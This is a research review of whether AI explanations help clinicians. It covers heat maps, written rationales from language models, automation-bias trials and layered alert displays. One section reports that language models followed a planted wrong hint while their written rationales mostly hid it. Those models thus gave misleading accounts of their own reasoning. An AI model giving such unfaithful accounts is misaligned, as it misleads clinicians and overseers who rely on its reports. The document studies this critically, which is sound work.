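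In another experiment from 2023, Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe two drugs. The AI's suggestions influenced the doctors' doses, but adding feature attributions did not increase that influence. Nicolson and colleagues note that how useful a doctor found the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations affected the prescription. In the ultrasound study, by contrast, participants who found explanations helpful tended to improve. That study had only ten participants, so it is weak evidence for relying on clinicians' own reports.

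Explanations can still do harm when they are wrong. In ten cases in the insulin study, He and colleagues kept the AI's recommended dose but shuffled the reasons, so that the weight given to one factor appeared beside another. Specialists checked that none of the resulting statements were medically plausible, and the clinicians did not know about the change. The benefit they had gained from genuine explanations shrank or turned into a loss, especially among junior doctors.

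That benefit was measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, which makes the result harder to interpret. A doctor who becomes less confident after reading nonsensical reasons has reacted sensibly. But the reasons were unrelated to the quality of the dose, so a doctor who abandoned a good dose because of them was worse off than if the AI had given no reasons. Explanations can therefore make doctors rely on AI too little as well as too much.

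### Explanations that help with checking and explanations that persuade

An explanation is most useful when it makes checking the AI's answer easier than solving the case from scratch. Suppose an AI reports a broken rib and draws an arrow to it. A doctor can look closely at that spot to see whether the bone is broken, instead of following 24 ribs from end to end. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* similarly concludes from earlier research that the benefit of explanations depends largely on whether they let users verify the output.

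When an AI's answer fails the doctor's check, the doctor has to solve the case from the beginning. If solving a case takes time T and a share q of answers fail, checking saves time only when each check takes less than (1 − q)T. For example, if a reading takes 60 seconds and 20 percent of the AI's answers fail, each check must take less than 48 seconds.

Many explanations don't make an AI's prediction easier to check. An explanation of a sepsis prediction might attribute 30 percent of the estimated risk to the patient's heart rate. The doctor can confirm that the recorded heart rate is correct, which is worth doing because records contain errors. But to judge whether heart rate should account for 30 percent of the risk, she would have to predict sepsis herself. It is also hard to explain a negative finding in a way that a doctor can check. If a model finds no rib fractures on an X-ray, there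 is nothing to mark on the image, so a doctor who wants to be sure still has to examine all 24 ribs.

An explanation that a clinician can't check may still persuade her, and may do so equally well whether the AI is right or wrong. In signal detection terms, such an explanation shifts her response bias towards accepting advice but leaves her discrimination unchanged. The formula for an advised clinician's accuracy shows why this is easy to miss. The table compares two hypothetical explanations with no explanation, for a clinician who is right 80 percent of the time unaided. The acceptance rates are for advice that contradicts her own answer.

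| Explanation | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Final accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Final accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 20% | 84.5% | 77.7% |
| Persuades | 54% | 37% | 86.8% | 74.6% |
| Helps her check | 54% | 10% | 88.9% | 83.3% |

The persuasive explanation leaves d′ at 0.43, the same as with no explanation. In a trial with a good AI, it would still raise the clinician's score by more than two percentage points and so look like a success. With a poor AI, it lowers her score by three points, leaving her further below the 80 percent she would have scored alone. An experiment can distinguish between the two kinds of explanation only if it includes enough wrong advice and reports those cases separately. The gains in the earlier table of four experiments don't distinguish between the two.

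The distinction may also explain why studies disagree about who benefits from explanations. In the x-ray study, explanations helped the less specialized physicians most. In the insulin study, only junior clinicians became significantly more accurate with explained AI. But in the melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from explanations than others did. Those who rarely used dermoscopy did best with the unexplained answer and lost the most when they also saw explanations.

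An emergency physician who might overlook a shadow on an x-ray can often recognize it once an arrow points there. Deciding whether the dots at the edge of a mole are a sign of melanoma takes training, and even trained clinicians disagree. Chanda and colleagues measured how far pairs of clinicians chose the same features for the same image, and the average was 0.28 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap). If clinicians can't agree on which features are present, naming the features doesn't give them an easy way to check the diagnosis. The studies' results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others, but this is a guess, since none of the studies measured how long checking took or how well people did it.

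The type of user also matters for written explanations. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a study of skin disease in which non-experts deferred to a language model even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors.

### Do some kinds of explanation work better?

In Haag's meta-analysis, the added gain was 0.11 for feature attributions (a category that includes heat maps), 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type of explanation. For example, a counterfactual may suit someone exploring how a model works but slow down someone who has to classify an image quickly.

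Studies of clinicians hint at a different ranking of explanation types. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI predictions from medical images. In several, explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the AI. Heat maps and other attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear.

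That ranking is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A radiologist can compare her patient's image with a similar one, or look for a named sign, whereas with a colored patch she has to work out what the AI found there. Ud Din and colleagues call the research "methodologically fragile", and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians, which would include the insulin study, as being at high risk of bias. Two of the experiments described above also found no clear benefit from the favored types. Chanda's AI named medical concepts and barely changed accuracy. The ultrasound AI pointed to similar images of other fetuses, and the gain of 1.4 days could easily be due to chance.

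Some explanations make clinicians' decisions worse. Cabitza (2023) uses the term "white-box paradox" for the way making an AI more transparent can fail to improve its users' diagnoses or make them less accurate. One possible cause is the extra reading. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar explanations take clinicians' attention away from the case, although they did not measure this. Their participants took about 17 seconds per image with the AI's answer alone and 20 with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance.

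Language models can also write out their reasons. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment with radiologists on the best format for these explanations.

### The case against explaining individual predictions

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi (who later worked on the x-ray study with Gaube) and two colleagues argued that hospitals should not rely on explanations of individual predictions to establish that an AI is safe. They recommended "rigorous internal and external validation" instead, which means thoroughly testing the AI's accuracy on patients from the hospital where it was developed and from elsewhere. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though nobody fully understands how.

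One concern about heat maps is that they show which area of an image influenced the AI's prediction, but not which feature in that area. Chanda and colleagues, who share this concern, describe a dermatologist whose AI diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of a lesion. If she finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the AI detected it too. But the AI may have responded to something else there, such as a ruler or a surgical pen mark, which often appear in photographs of melanomas. Her own observation would then make the AI seem more reliable than it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes.

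The explanation may also be inaccurate. Most methods for explaining a complex model run separately after the model has produced its output, and they can misrepresent what it did. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which many heat-map methods produced explanations that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain. They also cite research that found explanations ineffective at exposing models that had learned misleading associations. Jabbour's experiment suggests that clinicians may not act on such a problem even when an explanation reveals it.

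Making explanations more sensible can create a new problem, because the explanations can improve without any change to the model's advice. In the insulin study, three specialists reviewed the AI's explanations, and the researchers added rules to the explanation method until the results matched medical knowledge. The share of statements that specialists rated as fully correct rose from 52.5 to 74.3 percent, but the model that chose the doses stayed the same.

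In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a reduced dose of insulin, and the original explanation listed the rise as a reason to give less insulin. That makes no medical sense, and after the researchers added a rule against it, the explanation listed the rise as a reason to give more. If the original explanation had misdescribed the model, the rule corrected it, but if the rise did lower the model's recommended dose, the rule hid a dangerous error from the doctor who was supposed to catch it. The specialists' ratings can't show which happened, because they measured whether the explanations agreed with medicine, not with the model.

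One clinician in the ultrasound study wrote that if an algorithm "has been proven to be accurate", then "this is as much explanation as I need".

One defense of explanations comes from Chanda and colleagues, who agree that validation is important but say that clinicians also need reasons to trust the AI, and that explanations in a dermatologist's own terms can provide them. In their results, explanations increased clinicians' trust in the AI but did not make them better at using it, so the extra trust was not clearly justified. That trust might still lead more clinicians to adopt a useful AI, which could matter more to patients than a percentage point of accuracy in an experiment.

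Another argument for explanations is legal. Chanda and He both say that European data protection law requires hospitals to be able to explain decisions based on algorithms. Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to interpret its output correctly. Nicolson and colleagues object that the Act is based on the assumption that explanations will improve oversight, even though explanations made some clinicians in their study less accurate. A hospital may have to provide explanations by law, but it shouldn't count them as a safeguard without testing them on its own staff.

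The best reply to Ghassemi is that validation measures an AI's average performance, while a clinician has to decide about one patient. A dermatologist who knows that the AI is right in 69 percent of its disagreements with her still doesn't know whether it is right about a particular mole. Validation can also go out of date, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. Clinicians therefore need some information about the individual case to do more than follow the AI or ignore it.

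That reply supports a narrower set of explanations than developers usually offer. An arrow to a suspected fracture is useful because it shows the doctor where to find evidence about the patient. She can look at the bone and decide for herself without knowing or believing anything about how the AI works. All of Ghassemi's objections still apply to a heat map or a list of weights that she can use only as evidence about the AI, and no experiment described here has shown that such an explanation helps clinicians reject wrong advice.

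## Do written rationales from language models help clinicians or mislead them?

Showing experienced clinicians a written rationale has not clearly made them more accurate than showing them only the AI's answer, and rationales make people with less training more likely to accept wrong answers. The best result in favor of rationales comes from radiologists who did better with step-by-step reasons than with a diagnosis alone. Most of that gain probably came from the model happening to be right more often in that format.

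Suppose an AI system labels a chest x-ray as pneumonia. A heat map would color part of the right lung. A language model might write that the lower right lung is opaque and that the patient's fever and high white cell count also point to pneumonia. The text gives the doctor more to check, because she can look for the opacity and look up the blood count. A heat map can highlight the wrong area, but a language model can also invent a test result, and its text would read just as smoothly if the lung were clear or nobody had taken blood.

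The two kinds of explanation also come from different processes. Software calculates a heat map from the workings of the model that made the prediction, although the map can misrepresent them. A language model produces its reasons like all its text, a word or part of a word at a time, and nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached its answer. Researchers call the reasons a chain of thought when the model writes them before the answer. They then become part of the input for the answer and often make it more accurate. If the model writes its reasons afterwards, they may just fit the answer it has already given. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that products may hide the original chain of thought from users or show them a summary, which a smaller model may have written.

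### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A rationale is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. It can be faithful without being medically sound, or the reverse. To test faithfulness, researchers usually change something in the question or the rationale and see whether the answer changes.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one test they added a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A doctor reading the explanations would usually have found a medical argument for an answer that came from the prompt.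 The hints were blunt, and developers train these models to follow what users tell them. But in a hospital, a colleague's suspicion in a referral letter could have a similar effect, as a clinician's wrong diagnosis did when Lopez and colleagues gave it to models.

Another of their tests gives weaker evidence. Each model listed up to five reasons and quoted the words in the question that supported each. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time, and only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer. They take this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness, but exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. A doctor who diagnosed a heart attack from chest pain, an abnormal ECG and a blood test would keep the diagnosis if one of the three were missing, even if all three were her real reasons.

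The researchers also report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they turned right answers wrong. But ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers to correct, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

Smaller and older models sometimes wrote rationales for a different question from the one they were given. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models by changing details such as a patient's age or the severity of a disease. After 72.9 percent of these edits, the chain of thought didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. When the researchers changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic" in a question about prevention, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug.

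Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A chain of thought can also leave out a new age because the age makes no difference. But corrupting the written steps hardly changed the models' accuracy, which suggests that the steps often contributed little to the answer. The 72.9 percent is an average over models that ranged from 26 to 96 percent, and it excludes the three commercial models tested, whose chains of thought were not available.

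A model's accuracy does not indicate how faithful its reasons are. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct clinical answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. This may be because a model can answer an easy question without the written steps, so changing them does not change the answer. The paper also warns that several runs can agree on an answer while giving different reasons for it.

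How much an unfaithful rationale matters depends on how the doctor uses it. If it prompts her to check the lower right lung, she can see for herself whether the lung is opaque, however the model arrived at pneumonia. She goes wrong if she treats the text as a record of what the model took into account, for instance by assuming that it adjusted a dose for kidney function because the text mentions the kidneys. Greater faithfulness would fix that problem, but as Lack and colleagues note, an explanation can be a perfectly faithful account of how a model reached a wrong answer.

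### The radiologists who did better with step-by-step reasons

In late 2025, Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI. The others saw output from a February 2024 version of GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

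| Format | Radiologists | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain over no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | | |
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 30 | 13 of 20 (first on the list) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step reasoning beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), which is a large effect for an explanation. For comparison, 76 dermatologists gained 2.8 points from an AI that explained its diagnoses in dermatological terms, according to *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*.

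Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 don't support this:

| What GPT-4 got right | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis but not explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
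| Explanation but not diagnosis | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Neither | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when shown step-by-step reasoning (30.4 percent) as when shown only the diagnosis (25.0 and 30.6 percent). They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong than when it was correct. If they had been using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, wrong reasoning should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis.

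The 7.2 points seem to have come from two other differences. GPT-4 was right in one more case when it wrote out its reasoning, which added about 4.6 points because radiologists nearly always followed right advice. They also followed right advice a little more often, roughly 92 percent of the time compared with 89, which added another 2.6. One extra right answer in 20 could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that writing out the reasoning made GPT-4 more accurate.

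Spitzer and colleagues checked for this problem in two ways and got different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the diagnosis only. They then analyzed only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0 percent on these with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8 with the list and 89.6 with the diagnosis only, and the reasoning had no significant effect. This check could have missed a real benefit, because the percentages are consistent with a subset of only eight cases, which radiologists without AI already got right 77.6 percent of the time.

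The paper also reports that the lead over the bare diagnosis was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills (7.0 points, −0.9 to 14.9). But the same numbers appear for another comparison, so one of the two may be an error.

Of the three formats, the list of five diagnoses did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists gave its top diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of those cases, even though the correct one was second on the list in three of the seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities. Unlike the judicial protocol, the list also ranked the diagnoses by likelihood, which gave radiologists a verdict to follow. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189. The radiologists rated all three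 formats about equally helpful, so they didn't notice the difference.

### Laypeople, students and physicians

A larger experiment, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared written rationales with other explanations in skin diagnosis. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, 623 laypeople judged whether moles were melanomas, and 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students diagnosed conditions such as eczema, Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) lists the four formats: a prediction with a confidence score, similar images, a heat map, and text from a language model.

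All the explanations made laypeople more accurate on average, largely because people deferred to the AI. The text had the strongest effect, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that it raised laypeople's accuracy by 13.4 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 percent when the AI was wrong. A wrong prediction without text lowered accuracy by 14.6 percent. If these are percentage points, the text would help laypeople on average whenever the AI was right more than about 61 percent of the time, so the average result of a trial with an accurate AI could easily hide the harm. Laypeople also found vague or generic explanations more convincing, according to Zewe. Such explanations contain fewer claims that could turn out to be false or that a reader could check.

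Physicians' accuracy, by contrast, held steady when the AI was wrong, even if a convincing rationale came with the answer, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. But the rationale didn't help them do better either. They improved by 25.8 percent with the prediction alone and by 17.7 percent with the rationale, a difference that was not statistically significant. HospiMedica slightly overstates this by reporting that clinicians did best without an explanation. Physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with the rationale.

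Laypeople and physicians did different tasks, so medical training isn't the only possible explanation for the contrast between them. The students are a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. They deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did. According to Columbia DBMI, Xu's explanation is that experts check the AI's reasons against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat those reasons as evidence.

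Experience protected physicians less when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion. Those who saw it first deferred to it more, and most when it came with a written rationale. This is some reason to withhold the rationale until the physician has an opinion, even if the trials in which physicians answered first have shown no gain in overall accuracy.

### Physicians who followed wrong advice

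Other studies found physicians much easier to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

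Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95 percent interval 8.3 to 19.7). They chose the right main diagnosis in 76.1 percent of cases, while the others did so in 90.5 percent. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the adjusted difference on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

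The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also had no group that saw recommendations without reasons, so the wrong diagnoses alone may have misled the clinicians. The researchers designed the errors, which may have been easier or harder to spot than those GPT-4o makes by itself. Still, the result is discouraging for hospitals that hope a training course will prevent overreliance.

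Citations may be an especially persuasive part of a written answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers, first alone and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The paper also reports how they handled disagreements with the model:

| Advice | Adopted right advice when their own answer was wrong | Adopted wrong advice when their own answer was right |
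|---|---|---|
| Without a supporting citation | 34% | 8% |
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |
| All | 64% | 35% |

These are the hit rate and false alarm rate from signal detection theory. When the advice had no citation, physicians leaned towards keeping their own answer (c = 0.91) but were fairly good at telling right advice from wrong (d′ = 0.99). When it had one, they leaned towards accepting the advice (c = −0.56), and d′ fell to 0.35. So the citations seem to have made physicians more trusting and less able to tell right advice from wrong. But the answers with citations may have differed from those without in other ways, such as how plausible their errors were.

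Overall, these physicians accepted much more advice than the people in *Beyond AI advice*. The participants and tasks differed, but older findings that clinicians ignore AI may not apply to language models.

Clinicians can rely far too much on AI advice even when it comes without fluent text. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably helped build trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but reports that none of the studies it identified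 tested this directly. Orson Xu's experiment did compare text with a bare prediction, and found the text more misleading for laypeople but not clearly so for physicians.

### Does visible reasoning invite deference?

Lack and colleagues suggest why written reasoning might persuade people who ought to know better. A chain of thought often resembles a person thinking aloud, with phrases about weighing evidence or revising an assumption, so readers may treat the software as capable of judgment. They defer to it only when they also believe it knows more than they do. Its conclusion can then replace their own weighing of the evidence, when it should have been one more item to weigh.

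Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants, shown explanations that contradicted known medical facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't". They also cite research in which explanations increased trust even when their content was random. They conclude that developers and users should stop asking models to give users reasons, and that hospitals should rely on clinical studies instead, much as Ghassemi argued.

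The paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and it accepts that deference depends on the user and the task. Its recommendation is probably too broad. A trial can establish that an AI reads mammograms well, but a general language model answers too many kinds of question to test each one in a trial. When a physician asks about a rare drug interaction, a sentence naming the enzyme involved, unlike a bare "yes", gives her something to look up.

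Written rationales may mislead less if they include an answer's weaknesses. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were correct. Of the answers they accepted, 41.9 percent were wrong when they saw the model's reasoning and 43.6 percent when they saw a summary of it. This rate of false trust was very high for explanations that argued only for the answer and lowest for those that gave points for and against it. Nothing indicates that the participants were clinicians, so the result is only suggestive for medicine.

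Clinicians also know things that nobody entered into the system, and the AI's rationale can't draw on them. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that showing people an AI's reasoning made them trust the AI more but use less of the knowledge that only they had. In medicine, a doctor might notice at the bedside that a patient is confused, then disregard the observation because the AI's neat argument doesn't include it.

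### What the pooled trials can and can't settle

Trials comparing clinicians with and without language models don't isolate the effect of the rationale, and they have barely established the effect of the model itself. Wang and colleagues found ten peer-reviewed studies published up to June 2025 but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. In those two, clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any benefit or harm.

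Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together gave a clearer result, a gain of 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1), but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Three studies found no overall time saving. Language models improved the quality of clinical documents, but about 26 to 36 percent of the documents still contained factual errors or similar faults by the measures those studies used.

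Most earlier randomized trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a more realistic setting, spoken consultations in which the AI made suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient. The paper reports a sign of overreliance. This is a particular worry during a consultation because an early suggestion can influence which questions the physician asks next.

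### Which findings will outlast the models?

Some of these results are probably specific to the models tested. Many current models reason before they answer by default, so the accuracy gap between GPT-4's formats may have disappeared, along with most of the gain that Spitzer and colleagues measured. Newer models may also be less susceptible to hints. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, misleading input harmed the performance of Gemini 3 Pro far less than that of GPT-4o. However, a more accurate model does not necessarily give more faithful reasons.

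The findings about readers are more likely to last, because they depend on what the reader knows. A wrong diagnosis with a coherent argument is most dangerous for someone who can't check the argument, or who reads it before forming a view. Step-by-step reasoning makes such errors harder to notice from the text alone, because the reasons usually match the diagnosis. In Spitzer's experiment, GPT-4 never gave a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis in that format, so radiologists had no such contradiction to notice. Wrong reasons for a right diagnosis did little harm in that experiment but more in the insulin study, especially among junior doctors.

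Whether persuasion helps also depends on how accurate the model is. The table applies the formula for an advised clinician to the 46 physicians, who were right 70.8 percent of the time unaided. This assumes that their errors and the AI's are independent and that they would react to citations the same way however accurate the AI was.

| AI alone | Physician, advice without citations | Physician, advice with citations |
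|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| 90% | 79.2% | 86.4% |
| 97% | 80.3% | 91.2% |

Citations raise average accuracy once the AI is right more than about 76 percent of the time. With today's best models, a persuasive rationale may well lead to more correct diagnoses because it gets physicians to follow the AI. But the same physicians would abandon a right answer for a wrong one in 65 percent of the cases where the AI contradicted them and was wrong. A hospital that relies on its clinicians to catch the AI's errors would therefore weaken that safeguard in exchange for higher average accuracy.

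## What should a clinician be shown first, and what only on request?

A clinician should first see the AI's output, whether it conflicts with what she has already recorded, and any warning that it may not apply to her patient. Reasons, source data and details of the model can be available on request, as long as the software shows them automatically when a case is disputed or dangerous. The evidence for this design is indirect, because no published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians are more accurate when they see this information in stages or all at once.

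The reason to show clinicians some information only on request is the volume they already have to handle. According to *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026), clinicians who use AI decision support have to verify risk scores, acknowledge obvious alerts and explain any departure from the AI's recommendation. On wards and in intensive care, this can mean dozens of alerts per shift. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists alert fatigue, distrust and disrupted work among the reasons for the poor adoption of such systems.

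### Five layers for one patient

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man is on a ward two days after bowel surgery, and his doctor has recorded him as stable. An AI system that monitors patients' records then predicts that he will deteriorate within eight hours. A staged display could look like this:

| Layer | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| 1. Output and conflict | High risk of deterioration within 8 hours. You recorded "stable" at 14:10. |
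| 2. One reason, and the strongest evidence against | For: breathing rate up from 16 to 24 a minute. Against: normal lactate (a blood marker of poor oxygen supply) at 13:30. |
| 3. Source data | Each breathing rate with its time and the nurse's notes, and the laboratory report |
| 4. Reliability in similar past cases | Of 20 earlier surgical patients with this alert, 12 deteriorated. |
| 5. Model | Version, last update and training population: medical patients, none within a week of surgery |

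A single reason is quick to read and check, but it supports only the output. In the experiment on false trust described earlier, people were misled least when explanations gave points for and against the answer. The software has to pick a strong point against, however, because a weak one would make the output look better than if no counterargument were shown.

In the third layer, the doctor might find that a nurse counted the rate of 24 just after the man walked back from the bathroom. The model had only the number, so no explanation of its reasoning could have included this.

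The fourth layer may deserve a higher place. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study with 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, the most common practice, did not improve decisions. Showing how it had performed on similar earlier cases improved them, especially when the AI was wrong but confident, although participants did not report understanding the system any better. The study's summary calls them only "participants", so they may not have been clinicians.

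Local figures could help a clinician decide whether to defer to the AI. In the earlier example, an AI with 90 percent accuracy was right in 69 percent of its disagreements with a clinician who was right 80 percent of the time. If the AI is right only 60 percent of the time for surgical patients, and the clinician does as well with them as with others, that share falls to 27 percent. She should then keep her own view when they disagree about a surgical patient, even though she would defer to the AI if she went by its overall accuracy.

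Local figures also have weaknesses. Twelve out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 40 to 80 percent, so the display should give the counts and not just "60 percent". Some of the eight patients who stayed well may have done so because a doctor acted on the alert, which would make the AI look less reliable than it is. Someone also has to decide which patients count as similar. Matching them by age and diagnosis may leave out the recent operation that matters here.

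### What should open the next layer?

The simplest option is to show more when the doctor asks for it by clicking. She then reads only what she has a use for, but she has to suspect that something is missing and have the energy to look for it.

A trial in a busy emergency department suggests that this energy runs out. The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and Yesil (2026) summarizes it in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*. It covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units. In one unit, physicians could open SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models; the other unit did not have the tool. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68 to 30 percent over the four weeks. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

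The odds that a physician would open the software fell by 28 percent (95 percent interval 17 to 38) with each additional hour of a shift. If that rate held throughout, a physician with a 68 percent chance of opening it in her first hour would have an 18 percent chance in her eighth. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, although a more crowded department late in the shift could have the same effect. The odds of use were also about three times as high for radiology consultations. The trial measured whether physicians opened the software at all, and they would probably open a second layer of information inside it no more often.

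The software can compare its output with the doctor's entry and open the next layer if the two conflict, so the trigger doesn't depend on her curiosity. This fits the findings of *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations, in which ordinary users said they needed an explanation to check an AI they disagreed with, but often needed none when they got the prediction they expected. Requiring the doctor to make an entry before the AI's answer appears has the drawbacks described earlier, though for many alerts the software could use the diagnosis or plan already in the record. The next layer also stays closed when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake, because their answers don't conflict.

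The software can also open a layer automatically when the model is uncertain or the stakes are high. Uncertainty is the weaker trigger because it misses cases where the model is wrong but reports high confidence. The stakes don't depend on the model's assessment of itself, so a hospital can decide in advance to show the evidence with any recommendation to stop a blood thinner or give a drug with a narrow safe range, regardless of who agrees with it.

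A sensible display would open automatically when there is disagreement or the stakes are high, and leave everything else available on request. It has to open immediately, because in the simulated emergencies of *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, a third of decisions were made before the delayed recommendation appeared.

### Forty alerts in a shift

Suppose a doctor gets 40 alerts in a shift and four of them are wrong. She needs eight seconds to read the first layer and 60 to read a full explanation.

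| Display | Alerts opened in full | Reading time | Wrong alerts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation every time | 40 | 40 minutes | 4 |
| First layer, then eight alerts at random | 8 | 13 minutes | 0.8 on average |
| First layer, then every disagreement | about 10 | 16 minutes | about 3 |

The last row assumes, as before, that the doctor is right 80 percent of the time and that her errors are independent of the AI's. Staging saves time unless she opens more than 34 of the 40 alerts.

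A doctor who opens the eight alerts that look odd to her should do better than random choice, but how much better is unknown, and the value of a request button depends on it. The comparison between the first and third rows also depends on attention. Suppose she reads only ten explanations and recognizes 80 percent of the wrong alerts among them. She then catches about 2.6 of the four. Reading all 40 explanations would be safer only if she still recognized more than 64 percent of the wrong alerts. Nobody seems to have measured either rate on a ward.

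If clinicians and AI make the same errors as often as they did in the simulations of the hybrid confirmation tree, the third row is too optimistic, because the doctor would agree with more of the four wrong alerts and those alerts would stay closed.

### Warnings that must stay on the first screen

For the man recovering from surgery, the most important fact is that the model was not trained on patients like him, and that fact is in the bottom layer. After an operation, pain, drugs and blood loss all change the vital signs, so a pattern that predicts trouble in a medical patient may mean little in him. A doctor who opened only the second layer would weigh the breathing rate against the lactate and miss the reason to doubt the prediction.

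The display should show, beside the output, whether the patient falls outside the model's training population, because this differs from case to case and a mismatch can change the decision. The full description of that population can be available on request. Designers usually assign information to layers by type and put the training population near the bottom because it is the same for every patient, which works for the full description.

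The same reasoning applies to a few other warnings:

- An important input is missing, out of date or contradictory, for instance when the AI has used a potassium level from three days ago.
- The AI has not assessed something that it normally assesses.
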